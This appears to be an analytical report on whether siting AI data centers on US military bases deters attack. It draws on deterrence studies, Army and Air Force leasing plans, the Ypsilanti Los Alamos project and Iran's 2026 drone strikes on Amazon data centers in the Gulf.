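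The same study looked at troops the United States rushed to a region during a crisis. About two-thirds of all crises since 1946 grew into major clashes or war, but little more than a quarter did when the United States sent forces. There were only about two dozen such deployments, and Frederick and colleagues doubt that sending troops during a crisis can prevent a sudden attack by a capable adversary. Reinforcement requires warning, and a missile strike on a data center might come without any.

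In the working paper *Being There* (2017), Gartzke and Kagotani studied 45 American allies from 1950 to 2001. For each year, they calculated the share of an ally's rivals that started a militarised dispute with it. They compared growth in US spending on personnel in that country with growth in overall spending, and built a similar measure for troops elsewhere, giving more weight to those nearer the ally. They used a logit model to estimate how each factor changed the odds that a dispute would start. A rise of 100 percentage points in the measure for troops on the ally's soil cut the odds by about 9 percent, while the same rise in the measure for troops nearby roughly tripled them.

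The estimated benefit of troops on the spot depends on the statistical model. When Gartzke and Kagotani added a separate baseline for each ally, so that the model compared each country mainly with itself over time, that effect was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of nearby troops remained. They argue that their main model suits the data better, but the comparison over time is more relevant to co-location, where the question is what changes when a government puts its people beside something that had none.

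Their explanation of why troops deter also differs from Schelling's. They think stationed troops deter more by showing which allies Washington values most than by any power to force it into a war. The troops show this because money spent on soldiers in one country is not available for another. A company's spending on a data center would not show what Washington values, but public spending on protecting the site might.

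Frederick and colleagues link nearby heavy units with less conflict, while Gartzke and Kagotani link nearby troops with more. The results could both be right, because Frederick and colleagues counted units by type and Gartzke and Kagotani tracked changes in spending on all personnel. Governments also tend to send troops to dangerous places, which can make the troops look useless or harmful even where they help, though Gartzke and Kagotani looked for this problem and found no evidence of it. Together, the two studies give little support to a confident claim that a small local force deters attack.

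### The case for small forces

In the doctoral dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) argues that a small force can deter an attack, but only if the defender can then send enough troops to stop the attacker from taking the territory or to take it back. Slack calls this the capacity to escalate. A much stronger defender can take its time, because an attacker gains little from conquering a country that it will later lose, but a defender of roughly equal strength has to get its troops there before the country falls. Reiter and Poast worry about how quickly an attacker can take territory, and Slack replies that the attacker must also hold it.

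To test this, Slack took 36 crises between 1945 and 1986 in which one state tried to deter an imminent attack on another. Eleven involved a tripwire, which he defined as at least 300 military personnel facing local odds of eight to one or worse. The defender had the capacity to escalate in eight of the eleven, and none of those became a conventional war. Two of the other three became conventional wars, when India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961 and when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 despite the Greek troops there.

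If the capacity to escalate made no difference, both wars would still fall among those three cases by chance about 5 percent of the time (3 of the 55 possible pairs). That is suggestive, but every case in the comparison had a tripwire, so it is evidence about the value of the power behind the tripwire, not of the tripwire itself. Slack also counts any outcome short of conventional war as a success, including West Berlin in 1948 despite the blockade.

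Korea in 1950 is not among the eleven. Slack does not count noncombat forces as a tripwire, since an attacker may not expect them to fight, so by his definition a group of instructors does not test his theory. American officials at the time did count them, and on that view Korea is a case in which the defender could come back and did, but had not deterred the attack.

Slack adds case studies to the count, and his account of the Taiwan Strait contains the best evidence for co-location in this literature. In 1958 China held its fire when American warships escorted Taiwan's convoys, but its guns and ships attacked unescorted vessels. A few years earlier it had put off invading the Dachen islands while American ships patrolled there, and it attacked once they were gone. In both episodes American ships protected whatever was right beside them for as long as they stayed, and a data center on a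 base would resemble an escorted ship.

Chad is a less encouraging case. France posted a small force there in the 1980s to protect the country from Libya. At first, Libya bombed only places without French troops. When Chad's army grew stronger and went on the offensive, Libya began to attack sites where it knew French troops were stationed. It seems to have chosen targets such as runways, which it could damage without killing many people. A server hall on a large base would suit an attacker with the same aim.

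### A data center strike as a fait accompli

Stalin was hoping for a fait accompli. An attacker may count on the defender to accept the loss, but Reiter and Poast add that conquest may also strengthen the attacker, because captured ground is easier to defend and its resources can supply the attacker's army. Both make a counterattack harder. If Kim had taken the whole peninsula in a few weeks, the Americans would have had to invade it from the sea.

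A strike on a data center is over in minutes and leaves the defender nothing to recapture, but unlike a conquest, it does not strengthen the attacker's position. The attacker occupies no new ground, and the defender's aircraft, ships and missiles are still in place unless the strike hit them too. Washington could retaliate a month later about as easily as on the same night. The strike's speed therefore guarantees the damage but does not protect the attacker from punishment the way Stalin hoped a quick conquest would.

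The earlier model can put rough numbers on this. With the invented figures for a data center on civilian land (s = 0.8, V = 100, c = 20, p = 0.5, R = 100), the attacker expects to gain 80 and lose 70, for a net gain of 10. Suppose instead that the target is territory, and that a defender who responds wins it back four times out of five. The expected gain falls to 80 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 48, which is 22 less than the expected loss, so the attacker does not invade. If holding the ground makes a response so much harder that its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected gain rises to about 61 and the expected loss falls to 50, so invading brings a net gain of about 11. The conqueror needs that lower probability of a response to come out ahead, but an attacker who destroys a data center does not, because nobody can win the building back.

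Slack's defence of tripwires applies poorly to data centers for the same reason. He thinks a tripwire deters because reinforcements will deny the attacker its prize, and that conventional punishment alone is rarely enough. He expects a tripwire to deter air strikes only partly, since they can be aimed at places without defenders, and not to deter deniable attacks at all. Iraq's behaviour in 1994, when Saddam Hussein moved troops towards Kuwait, also suggests that the threat of air strikes deters less than ground forces do. Frederick and colleagues found that his government particularly feared American ground forces because it thought they could overthrow it and air strikes could not. Retaliation for a ruined data center would most likely come from the air.

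Reiter and Poast's remedy, a larger force, would not help a data center much. Twenty thousand soldiers could slow an army marching on Seoul, but they could not block a missile. Stationing more soldiers around a data center would put more lives at risk, and so make the tripwire stronger, but it would not make a strike more likely to fail. For a data center, the equivalent of the 1949 force would be air defences or a hardened building.

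An attacker might still gain time, which could benefit it much as captured ground would. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a lead in AI could become a lead in power, a rival that sets the leader back by a year can use that year to catch up, and may be harder to punish by then. The defender cannot recover its own compute, but it can destroy the attacker's, which would cancel the relative gain. It has no equivalent response in a war over territory. That threat has force against a country with large AI projects of its own, but very little against one that has none.

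## American bases that lease land for AI data centers

The United States stationed soldiers in West Berlin and South Korea partly to show that it would fight for them. The bases that the American armed forces now want to share with AI data centers are in the United States itself. An attacker already has good reason to expect a response to a missile strike on Texas or Tennessee, so putting a data center on a base there adds much less deterrence than a garrison did in Berlin.

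### What the Air Force and the Army are offering

In October 2025 the Air Force offered to lease a little over 3,000 acres at Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. More than two-thirds of the land is at Edwards, where the service tests aircraft. Leases can run for up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must build at least 100 megawatts of capacity but may do so in phases. Private companies will finance, own and run the centers. The Air Force expects the centers to "primarily support commercial use", and it neither requires nor guarantees that it will use any of them.

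The Air Force planned to choose its tenants by January 2026. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) describes "mixed results" from the offers that the Army, the Air Force and other agencies made in 2025. Developers seemed wary of federal leasing limits, environmental reviews and base security rules while comparable private land was still available.

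In March 2026 the Army chose the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, to build data centers at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center company, to build them at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to an Army spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, the Army will receive "a key portion" of the computing power as rent, for its "warfighting needs". The companies may sell the rest.

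Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina are at an earlier stage. Both are among nine bases in a request for proposals that the Army issued in November 2026, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) describes. A company must offer to build a power plant and may add a data center. The Army will reject proposals for a data center alone, as *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) also reports. It prefers hardened, physically isolated campuses that can handle Top Secret work, followed by very large commercial and AI centers. It does not promise to buy anything from either.

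| Base | Developer | Planned size | Lease | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle Group | 1,384 acres, 3 gigawatts | 50 years | Exclusive negotiations (spring 2026); opening planned for 2027 |
| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | 50 years | Exclusive negotiations (spring 2026); opening planned for 2029 |
| Fort Hood, Texas | None yet | Not set | 25 years, renewable | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |
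| Fort Bragg, North Carolina | None yet | Not set | 25 years, renewable | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

### The reasons they give

The Air Force told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it wanted to help keep America ahead in AI, get projects built faster and earn something from unused land. The U.S. Air Force's page for Edwards, *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, mentions backup power for the base and help with the upkeep of its gyms and chapels. The Army wants computing power without paying cash for it, and hopes private money will strengthen the defence industry and give its bases electricity when the public grid fails.

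Neither service lists deterrence. The closest statement comes from a June 2026 article by Marc Andersen, an assistant secretary of the Army, which Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) quotes. "The battlefield now begins long before the first shot is fired", he wrote, counting data centers among the places where it begins, along with mines, factories and power plants. That is a reason to think an enemy might attack data centers, but it contains no threat of a response.

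Both the Edwards page and National Law Review present security as an attraction. The Edwards parcels have the benefits of "military-patrolled federal property", which lowers a developer's risk from intruders. But this is a modest form of deterrence by denial, since patrols protect against thieves and vandals better than against missiles.

A base could still act as a tripwire without anybody having planned it that way, because the deaths of soldiers would anger the public just as much whatever the lease had been for. By keeping quiet, the services lose the part of the mechanism that depends on a promise. In Tomz's experiment, people punished a president for failing to carry out an explicit threat, and here no president has made one. The terms that the two law firms summarise contain no promise to treat an attack on a tenant as an attack on the base. They mostly limit what the Army owes. The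 Army will not put its own money into a project, guarantee the loans or let a lender take its land as security.

A rival's analysts might also suspect that developers choose bases for reasons unrelated to war, such as avoiding local opposition. Roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area in an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, and National Law Review suggests that bases now appeal to developers partly because local land-use rules have less force there. A company's move onto a base to escape a zoning dispute is not evidence of what Washington would fight for.

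### Home soil and forward deployment

The United States would almost certainly respond to an open missile strike on its own territory, whether the missile hit a barracks or a warehouse full of chips. On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda attacked the World Trade Center, a commercial office complex, and the Pentagon, and the United States responded to both attacks with one war. This suggests that the distinction between commercial and military property matters little when the attack is on American soil. But nearly 3,000 people died that day, so the case doesn't settle how the United States would treat a strike on an almost empty building.

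The earlier model illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker puts the chance of retaliation for a missile strike at 0.95 even if the data center stands in a business park. It expects to gain 80 and lose 115, so the strike is worth −35. Co-location can raise the chance of retaliation only to 1, which adds 5 to the attacker's expected cost. If co-location also has the side effects assumed earlier (V = 120, c = 10), the value of the strike rises to −14.

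| Case on American soil (invented numbers) | V | c | p | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian work on a civilian site | 100 | 20 | 0.95 | 80 | 115 | −35 |
| On a base, with no side effects | 100 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 120 | −40 |
| On a base, with a higher V and a lower c | 120 | 10 | 1 | 96 | 110 | −14 |
| Military work on a civilian site | 120 | 10 | 0.95 | 96 | 105 | −9 |

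The attacker holds back in every row, so on these numbers co-location at home is not reckless. But it more than halves the margin of safety, which matters because attackers can misjudge the chance of retaliation. The chance needed to deter a strike is 0.6 for the business park and 0.86 for the base with the side effects. An attacker that thought Washington was distracted by another war, or that the US president was bluffing, might well put the chance between those two figures, and would then be deterred from striking the business park but not the base.

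Co-location can add only 5 to the attacker's expected cost, so side effects that raise the target's value by just over 6 percent would cancel the benefit. The Air Force's leases may stay below that threshold if the tenants really do serve ordinary commercial customers. The Fort Bliss and Dugway centers will probably exceed it, because the Army is taking its rent in computing power and one of its senior officials has talked of using the centers for drone swarms and "real-time operational analysis". A campus that met the Army's first preference, for Top Secret work, would far exceed it, although it would have much of its military value wherever it was built.

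These calculations apply only in peacetime. If the two countries were already at war, the United States would be firing missiles anyway, and hitting one more target would add little to the punishment. Suppose it added only 20. The data center in the business park would then be worth 41 to the attacker and the one on the base 66, so an attacker with few long-range missiles would aim at the base. The tripwire is no longer useful once war has started, but the data center on the base keeps its extra military value for as long as the fighting lasts.

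A tripwire can add more deterrence abroad. In the original version of the model, co-location raised the chance of retaliation for a strike from 0.5, the figure for a civilian site, to 0.7. This adds 20 to the attacker's expected loss, four times as much as co-location can add on American soil. The leases the United States has offered so far are therefore in the places where a tripwire adds least.

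### Attacks below the threshold of war

The chance of retaliation for sabotage, small drone attacks or hacking is low even on American soil, so putting a data center on a military base might raise it a good deal.

The hypothetical saboteur in the earlier model expected a net gain of 8, with a 0.1 chance of retaliation. That chance has to rise only to 0.18 before sabotage is no longer worthwhile. But this assumes that the victim retaliates as severely against sabotage as against a missile, with a loss of 100 to the attacker. If the likely response is sanctions and the expulsion of some diplomats, with a loss of, say, 30, the chance of retaliation would have to reach 0.6. So putting a data center on a base would help a lot if it made Washington respond more severely, and much less if it only made a response somewhat more likely.

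The risk of sabotage depends first on whether a saboteur can get in. The Air Force intends, where it can, to "move the fence" so that the data center has its own entrance and its workers never pass through base security. Where it can't, the workers must meet the base's security requirements. Moving the fence protects the base from the tenant, which was Pettyjohn's worry, but it leaves the tenant with roughly the security of a business park and most of the soldiers farther from the target. Keeping the fence in place gives the tenant guards and background checks, but it brings several hundred or more outsiders onto the base, at least during construction.

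Someone can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would bar Chinese-built components from data centers on bases. According to Mother Jones, the Army objected that this "unworkable standard" would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. The Army's November request does exclude some foreign suppliers. But if the Army thought of these buildings as an extension of its own forces, it would presumably have welcomed the stricter rule, or at least objected on other grounds.

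The leases improve security most through the power supply. With a plant on the base, the data center would no longer depend on a power line that an attacker could cut miles away. But the Army wants the plant mainly for its own use. It requires the developer to start supplying the base within an hour of a grid failure and to continue for at least 14 days. The Air Force has asked for first claim on a developer's power in an outage. If the plant were too small to supply both the base and the data center, an attack on the public grid could shut down the data center while the base still had power.

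The record of drone flights over American bases suggests that putting a data center on military land may not bring a military response to a drone attack. For more than two weeks in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to some of the Air Force's most advanced fighters. Nearly a year later, the government still had not said who sent them, and it had retaliated against nobody. Those drones did no damage, and a drone that set fire to a server hall would have caused far more alarm. But officials could not respond at Langley because they could not name a culprit, and they would face the same obstacle after a fire.

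US officials have sometimes named the culprit in a hack, and the victim's status seems to have made little difference to their response. After North Korean hackers wrecked computers at Sony Pictures, a private film studio, in 2014, the US government publicly blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions. In 2020 it discovered that Russian spies had entered several federal departments through a software company's updates, and it responded by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. The comparison is imperfect because the Russians stole information while the North Koreans destroyed it. Even so, an intrusion into the government's own networks brought only a slightly stronger response than an attack on a film studio, and neither led to armed force. Whether a data center is on a military base would matter even less to a hacker than who owns it.

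### Would Washington treat the tenant as the state?

A government could use the lease as an excuse to play down an attack, because a private company owns the building and employs the staff. The law that permits these leases makes the base "the landlord, not the customer", as National Law Review puts it, and requires developers to accept limits on the government's duty to compensate them. After an unexplained fire, officials could truthfully say that a company had lost its property and that the police were investigating.

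The tripwire argument is reasonable at Fort Bliss and Dugway, because if an attack there destroyed part of the Army's own computing power, it would be hard to call the loss a private matter. Some of the Army's sites are also under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which would probably put federal investigators in charge from the start. That could slightly improve the odds of identifying the attacker, though the FBI would be very unlikely to ignore the sabotage of a billion-dollar data center in a business park.

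Officials seem to care more about what the compute does than where it is located. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was in a dispute over permits, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, supported it in a legal filing. He called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's model, "a matter of paramount national security" and said that the military had used it to help strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, Mother Jones reports. xAI built its main data centers on commercial land. If officials already speak this way about a private company's compute, a base lease adds little to their reasons for defending it, and it would not make them care about a center on Air Force land that only served shopping websites.

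### Ypsilanti Township

In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, military work is moving into a civilian area. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which developed the first atomic bomb, plan a $1.25 billion computing center near schools and houses in this community of about 55,000 people. The university's regents approved it by seven votes to one in November 2026, according to Giella's *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (2026), and construction should start in late 2027. The project's leader confirmed at a town hall that Los Alamos would use 90 percent of the facility, according to Truthout's *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research*. A deputy director of the laboratory says in The Eastern Echo's *Frustration clouds U-M Los Alamos data center project* (2026) that one of the center's two computers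 would be for "the nuclear weapons program; not exclusively".

Residents object to the noise, the water use and the weapons research, and some fear an attack. In March 2026 the township's attorney, Douglas Winters, told its trustees that the university and the laboratory had put "a big bulls eye target on this entire township" (404 Media, *Tiny Township Fears Iran Drone Strikes Because of New Nuclear Weapons Datacenter*). He pointed to the Amazon servers that Iranian drones had just disabled in the Gulf and doubted that the American military could stop such drones at home. The trustees adopted a resolution against the project later that month, and township documents described the center as a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk".

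The university and the laboratory replied in July with a joint letter to the local congresswoman, Debbie Dingell. Grasso (2026), then the university's president, and Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, wrote that the label came from the township, not from any state or federal agency, and should not suggest any known threat. They wrote that the center would hold no nuclear material and called it a scientific research center, "not a military installation". The University of Michigan also states on its website that the center will give no real-time support to military operations in a conflict.

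These answers deal with accidents better than with attacks. An enemy would care what the computers were for, and according to the same letter, the laboratory's work there could serve its mission of providing nuclear deterrence options for the armed forces. The university tells residents that facilities handling sensitive information belong at specialised federal sites, but its plans include a 240,000-square-foot federal building for work that includes classified research. The laboratory has told reporters that it has committed no money and that the classified center is not in the budget projections of the agency that oversees it. If the laboratory never signs, an enemy would lose most of its reason to attack the site.

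If it does sign, the township is still an unlikely target. Simulations of an ageing nuclear stockpile are useful over years, so destroying the computers would do little for an enemy trying to win a short war. Michigan is also thousands of miles from Iran, while the Gulf is close to it. An enemy could smuggle drones in, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it launched them from trucks near Russian air bases, but it would then be attacking the American homeland openly or hoping that nobody found out. The last row of the earlier table roughly matches this case and values the strike at −9 to the attacker. Winters is right that the military work makes an attack more attractive, since the same building with only civilian work scores −35.

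Putting the computers on a base would improve the score only from −9 to −14, too little to justify a move. The better reason to move them is that fewer civilians would be nearby if the deterrent failed. One of the trustees, Karen Lovejoy Roe, asked why Los Alamos didn't build the center where it plans to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. But a site on a base can still be close to civilians. Some of the sites that the Army considered for a data center at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing.

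## American data centers in the Gulf as a security guarantee, and Iran's strikes of March 2026

A tripwire could add more deterrence in the Arab states of the Persian Gulf than on American soil. Iran, their most dangerous neighbor, had reason to doubt that the United States would fight for them, and several of their governments hoped that hosting American data centers would remove that doubt. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The strikes are weaker evidence against that hope than they seem, because the United States had attacked Iran the day before.

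### The Gulf's insurance policy

Days before the war, Semafor reported that Gulf states were betting that the United States would protect them if they became critical partners of companies like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar wanted the investment anyway, to depend less on oil, and saw protection as a further benefit.

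This reasoning depends more on what Washington values than on Schelling's idea of tied hands. Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin set it out in *If Compute is the New Oil*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies published as war approached. AI companies need more electricity than the American grid can quickly supply, while the Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest but need American chips. Yacoubian and Zabin argued that if compute became as important as oil, it would tie Washington to the Gulf, even though official US strategy treats the region as less important than before. They warned that Iran and its allies might attack data centers as they had attacked pipelines and refineries, and they did not claim that this tie would frighten Iran.

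The Gulf governments therefore hoped both that Iran would not dare to attack and that Washington would defend them if it did. Cook's insurance metaphor fits the second hope better, since an insurance policy pays out only after a loss.

Semafor also doubted that investment had secured American promises. Qatar obtained a non-binding security guarantee in 2025 and Saudi Arabia a defence agreement, but both arguably resulted more from ordinary diplomatic lobbying than from pledges of money.

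### Stargate UAE and Al Dhafra Air Base

The most ambitious project was a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. G42 is building it with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States.

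The site is near Al Dhafra, an air base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi that hosts American troops, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. This is the closest thing to co-location outside the United States, but the campus is beside the base rather than on it, and the project is Emirati. The location was not public until Iran revealed it in April 2026, so it is unlikely that anyone meant it as a signal to Iran. The planners may have chosen the site only because the land was flat and empty.

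The American stake in the campus was also smaller than the publicity implied. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, but well over a year after the announcement it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress". An attacker that knew OpenAI had no lease would have had less reason to see the campus as American.

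### The strikes and the damage

The war began on Saturday, February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn the next day, Shahed drones, which are cheap and carry explosives, hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*. (Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy.)

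Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, at first said only that "objects" had struck its buildings, according to The Stack. By the afternoon of March 2, Pacific time, it was blaming drones, in a notice quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

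The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Responsible Statecraft describes people who could not pay for taxis, open their bank accounts or order food. Some governments could not legally follow the advice to move sensitive public data abroad, because they had passed laws requiring it to stay inside the country.

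Accounts differ on whether Iran also struck a data center in Bahrain. Amazon said that a drone had landed "in close proximity" to its site there and damaged its infrastructure. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had targeted the site, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a drone aimed at the site could have landed near it. Amazon could inspect the damage, so its account of the landing is more reliable, and writers who list three direct hits are wrong about Bahrain. It is harder to establish whether Iran was aiming at the site, because Iran had an interest in presenting a near miss as a success, and Bahrain offered other targets, including the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Iran's aim is clearer in the UAE,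 where drones hit two Amazon buildings, which is unlikely to have happened by accident.

Amazon lost a second group of data centers in Bahrain in April, which took all its services there offline. Vogt and Kollars wrote for the Modern War Institute that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the first strikes. That attack is less well established than the Amazon strikes, and Reuters' September account of the damage lists only Amazon's sites. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), neither Amazon nor the Bahraini or American government confirmed the claim. The hub had been offline for months, so the missiles would have done little further harm to customers.

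On September 15 Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost. It had exhausted every option for recovering data stored only in Bahrain, and it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centers that back one another up). Cloud companies keep copies in several zones so that data survives the loss of one. In Bahrain the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", the company said in a notice quoted in Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Amazon promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

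### Iran's reasons

Iranian state media said Iran attacked the site in Bahrain in March because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Later that month the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The list included the big American technology companies and G42. Responsible Statecraft counts 29 targets, perhaps because it counts sites rather than companies.

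The accusation had some basis. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that the American military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, and that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon has data centers all over the world, and the military could have used computers in Virginia, beyond Iran's reach, so the reports do not show that the damaged buildings did any of that work.

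In July Iran justified the attack as retaliation, not by citing military use of the data centers. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* quotes a statement in which the Revolutionary Guards called the missile attack a response to American air strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which they described as a non-military facility under construction.

Iran's explanations for its strikes weaken one part of the case against co-location, the argument that military work invites an attack. Its March statement fits that argument, but in July Iran justified an attack on Amazon without mentioning military work, so a strictly civilian Amazon site might not have been safe either. Responsible Statecraft notes that Iran did not target Chinese data centers in the Gulf. Being American seems to have been enough to attract an attack, as one would expect in a war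 with the United States. Whether the strikes were lawful is a separate question.

### Washington's response

American aircraft were already bombing Iran when the drones hit Amazon's buildings, so nobody could tell whether any later American strike was punishment for the drone attack. Washington does not seem to have threatened a specific penalty for attacks on data centers, either before March 1 or afterwards, so the attack can hardly show that such a threat failed.

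The United States behaved differently over shipping. On July 8, three months after agreeing to a truce with Iran, it launched new strikes on the country and said they were a response to an attack on a commercial ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Trump suspended the ceasefire that day. Washington was therefore willing to use force over commercial property in the region. But much of the world's oil passes through the strait, and the attack came during a truce, when a response could still affect what happened next.

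American policy on Gulf data centers has mostly been about chips. In July the administration let G42 and American companies in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without export licences, which suggests that it still wanted the projects to go ahead. In November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers overseas, and the Commerce Department introduced rules to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around its chip controls. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) suggests that the tax threat might help Gulf companies that compete with American ones. But the threat weakens the insurance theory, because a president who wants to tax companies for building data centers abroad probably sees the buildings as business that America has lost, and would be unlikely to start a war over one.

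Brookings warns that if expensive training clusters become concentrated abroad, the United States may end up making additional security commitments to defend them, which is what the Gulf states hope for. Officials who share that concern have a reason to limit what they build in the Gulf, or to say in advance that a data center there carries no promise of protection.

### Why the threat of war could not work in March

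Neither American ownership nor American bases in the same countries protected Amazon's sites from the strikes. The United States had been building up its forces in the region, so Iran could not have overlooked them. But a tripwire deters by threatening to bring a state into a war, and by March 1 the United States was already fighting this one, which it had started. Whether Iran hit Amazon's sites therefore could not affect whether the United States intervened.

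In the earlier model of a data center on American soil, the cost of retaliation, R, fell from 100 to 20 once war had begun. The table applies the same reduction to a site abroad.

| Site (invented numbers) | Attacker's net gain in peacetime (R = 100) | Attacker's net gain in war (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| On civilian land (p = 0.5) | +10 | +50 |
| On a base, with no side effects (p = 0.7) | −10 | +46 |
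| On a base, with a higher V and a lower c (p = 0.7) | +16 | +72 |

In war, the base reduces the attacker's gain by only 4, compared with 20 in peacetime, so the strike goes ahead. Even certain retaliation would not deter the strike on civilian land, because the attacker would gain 80 and lose only 40.

A state at war can still deter some attacks if it has held back a severe enough punishment. If the chance of retaliation is 0.7, the extra punishment would have to exceed about 86 to protect the on-base site in the second row, which is almost as much as the entire peacetime retaliation. Washington may have had a punishment that large available. Trump at one point threatened to attack Iran's power stations, and he could have reserved that threat for attacks on data centers. But a state that has already killed the enemy's leader has few such punishments left, and it will want to save them for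 protecting things it values more than a company's servers.

An exposed American asset can also give the enemy leverage. The Gulf data centers were within easy reach of Iran's drones, so Iran could threaten to destroy them if the United States attacked. This did not stop Washington from attacking in February. If American companies had put a large share of their best chips in the Gulf, a president might have been more cautious, and the Gulf states would have welcomed that caution. Responsible Statecraft says that they had lobbied against the war and that Washington did not consult them before starting it.

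Amazon's data centers were not on American bases, so the strikes provide little direct evidence about co-location. But Iran also attacked the bases, including Al Dhafra, which suggests that putting the servers on one would not have protected them in this war, although they might have had better air defences.

Stargate UAE appears to have escaped damage despite its position near Al Dhafra. A few days before the April truce, a Revolutionary Guards general published satellite images of the site and warned that nothing was hidden from Iran. The site's escape can't be credited to the American troops next door, because the buildings were unfinished, not yet running, and held little to destroy.

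### Two earlier attacks in the Gulf

Two attacks before the war better show how Washington reacts to damage in the region when it still has a choice. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil-processing sites and halted about half of the kingdom's production. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, claimed the attack, but Washington blamed Iran. Trump said the United States was "locked and loaded". He then imposed sanctions and sent more troops, but did not openly strike Iran.

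This case counts against the idea that compute will protect the Gulf as oil supposedly has. The United States was at peace, cared a great deal about oil, had thousands of troops nearby, and believed it knew who was responsible, yet it did not go to war. The oil sites belonged to Saudi Arabia, so Washington might react more strongly to an attack on an American company. But the attack did more damage to the world economy than the loss of any single data center in the Gulf would have done.

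In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and the next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran gave advance warning, and the missiles killed nobody. Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. He had strong reasons to want the fighting over, and Iran was responding to an American attack, so he might have answered an unprovoked strike differently. Even so, the attack shows that hitting an American base does not commit a president to retaliate if the attacker takes care to avoid casualties. An attacker could take at least as much care when striking a data center on a base.

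It is harder to tell why Iran left data centers alone before the war. Amazon had operated in Bahrain since 2019 and in the UAE since 2022, and Iran did not attack its sites, even in June 2025. A supporter of the insurance theory could say that the threat of American retaliation had worked for years and failed only when Washington began the war itself. But Iran also left most other buildings in the Gulf alone, so the record is equally consistent with it having had nothing to gain from attacking data centers.

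### The revised plan for the UAE, and Iran's new threats

Reuters reported on September 11 that Emirati officials began to review their AI plans soon after the first strikes. Four of its sources said that the 5-gigawatt project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction. They were also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. The new plan was still not final by late October.

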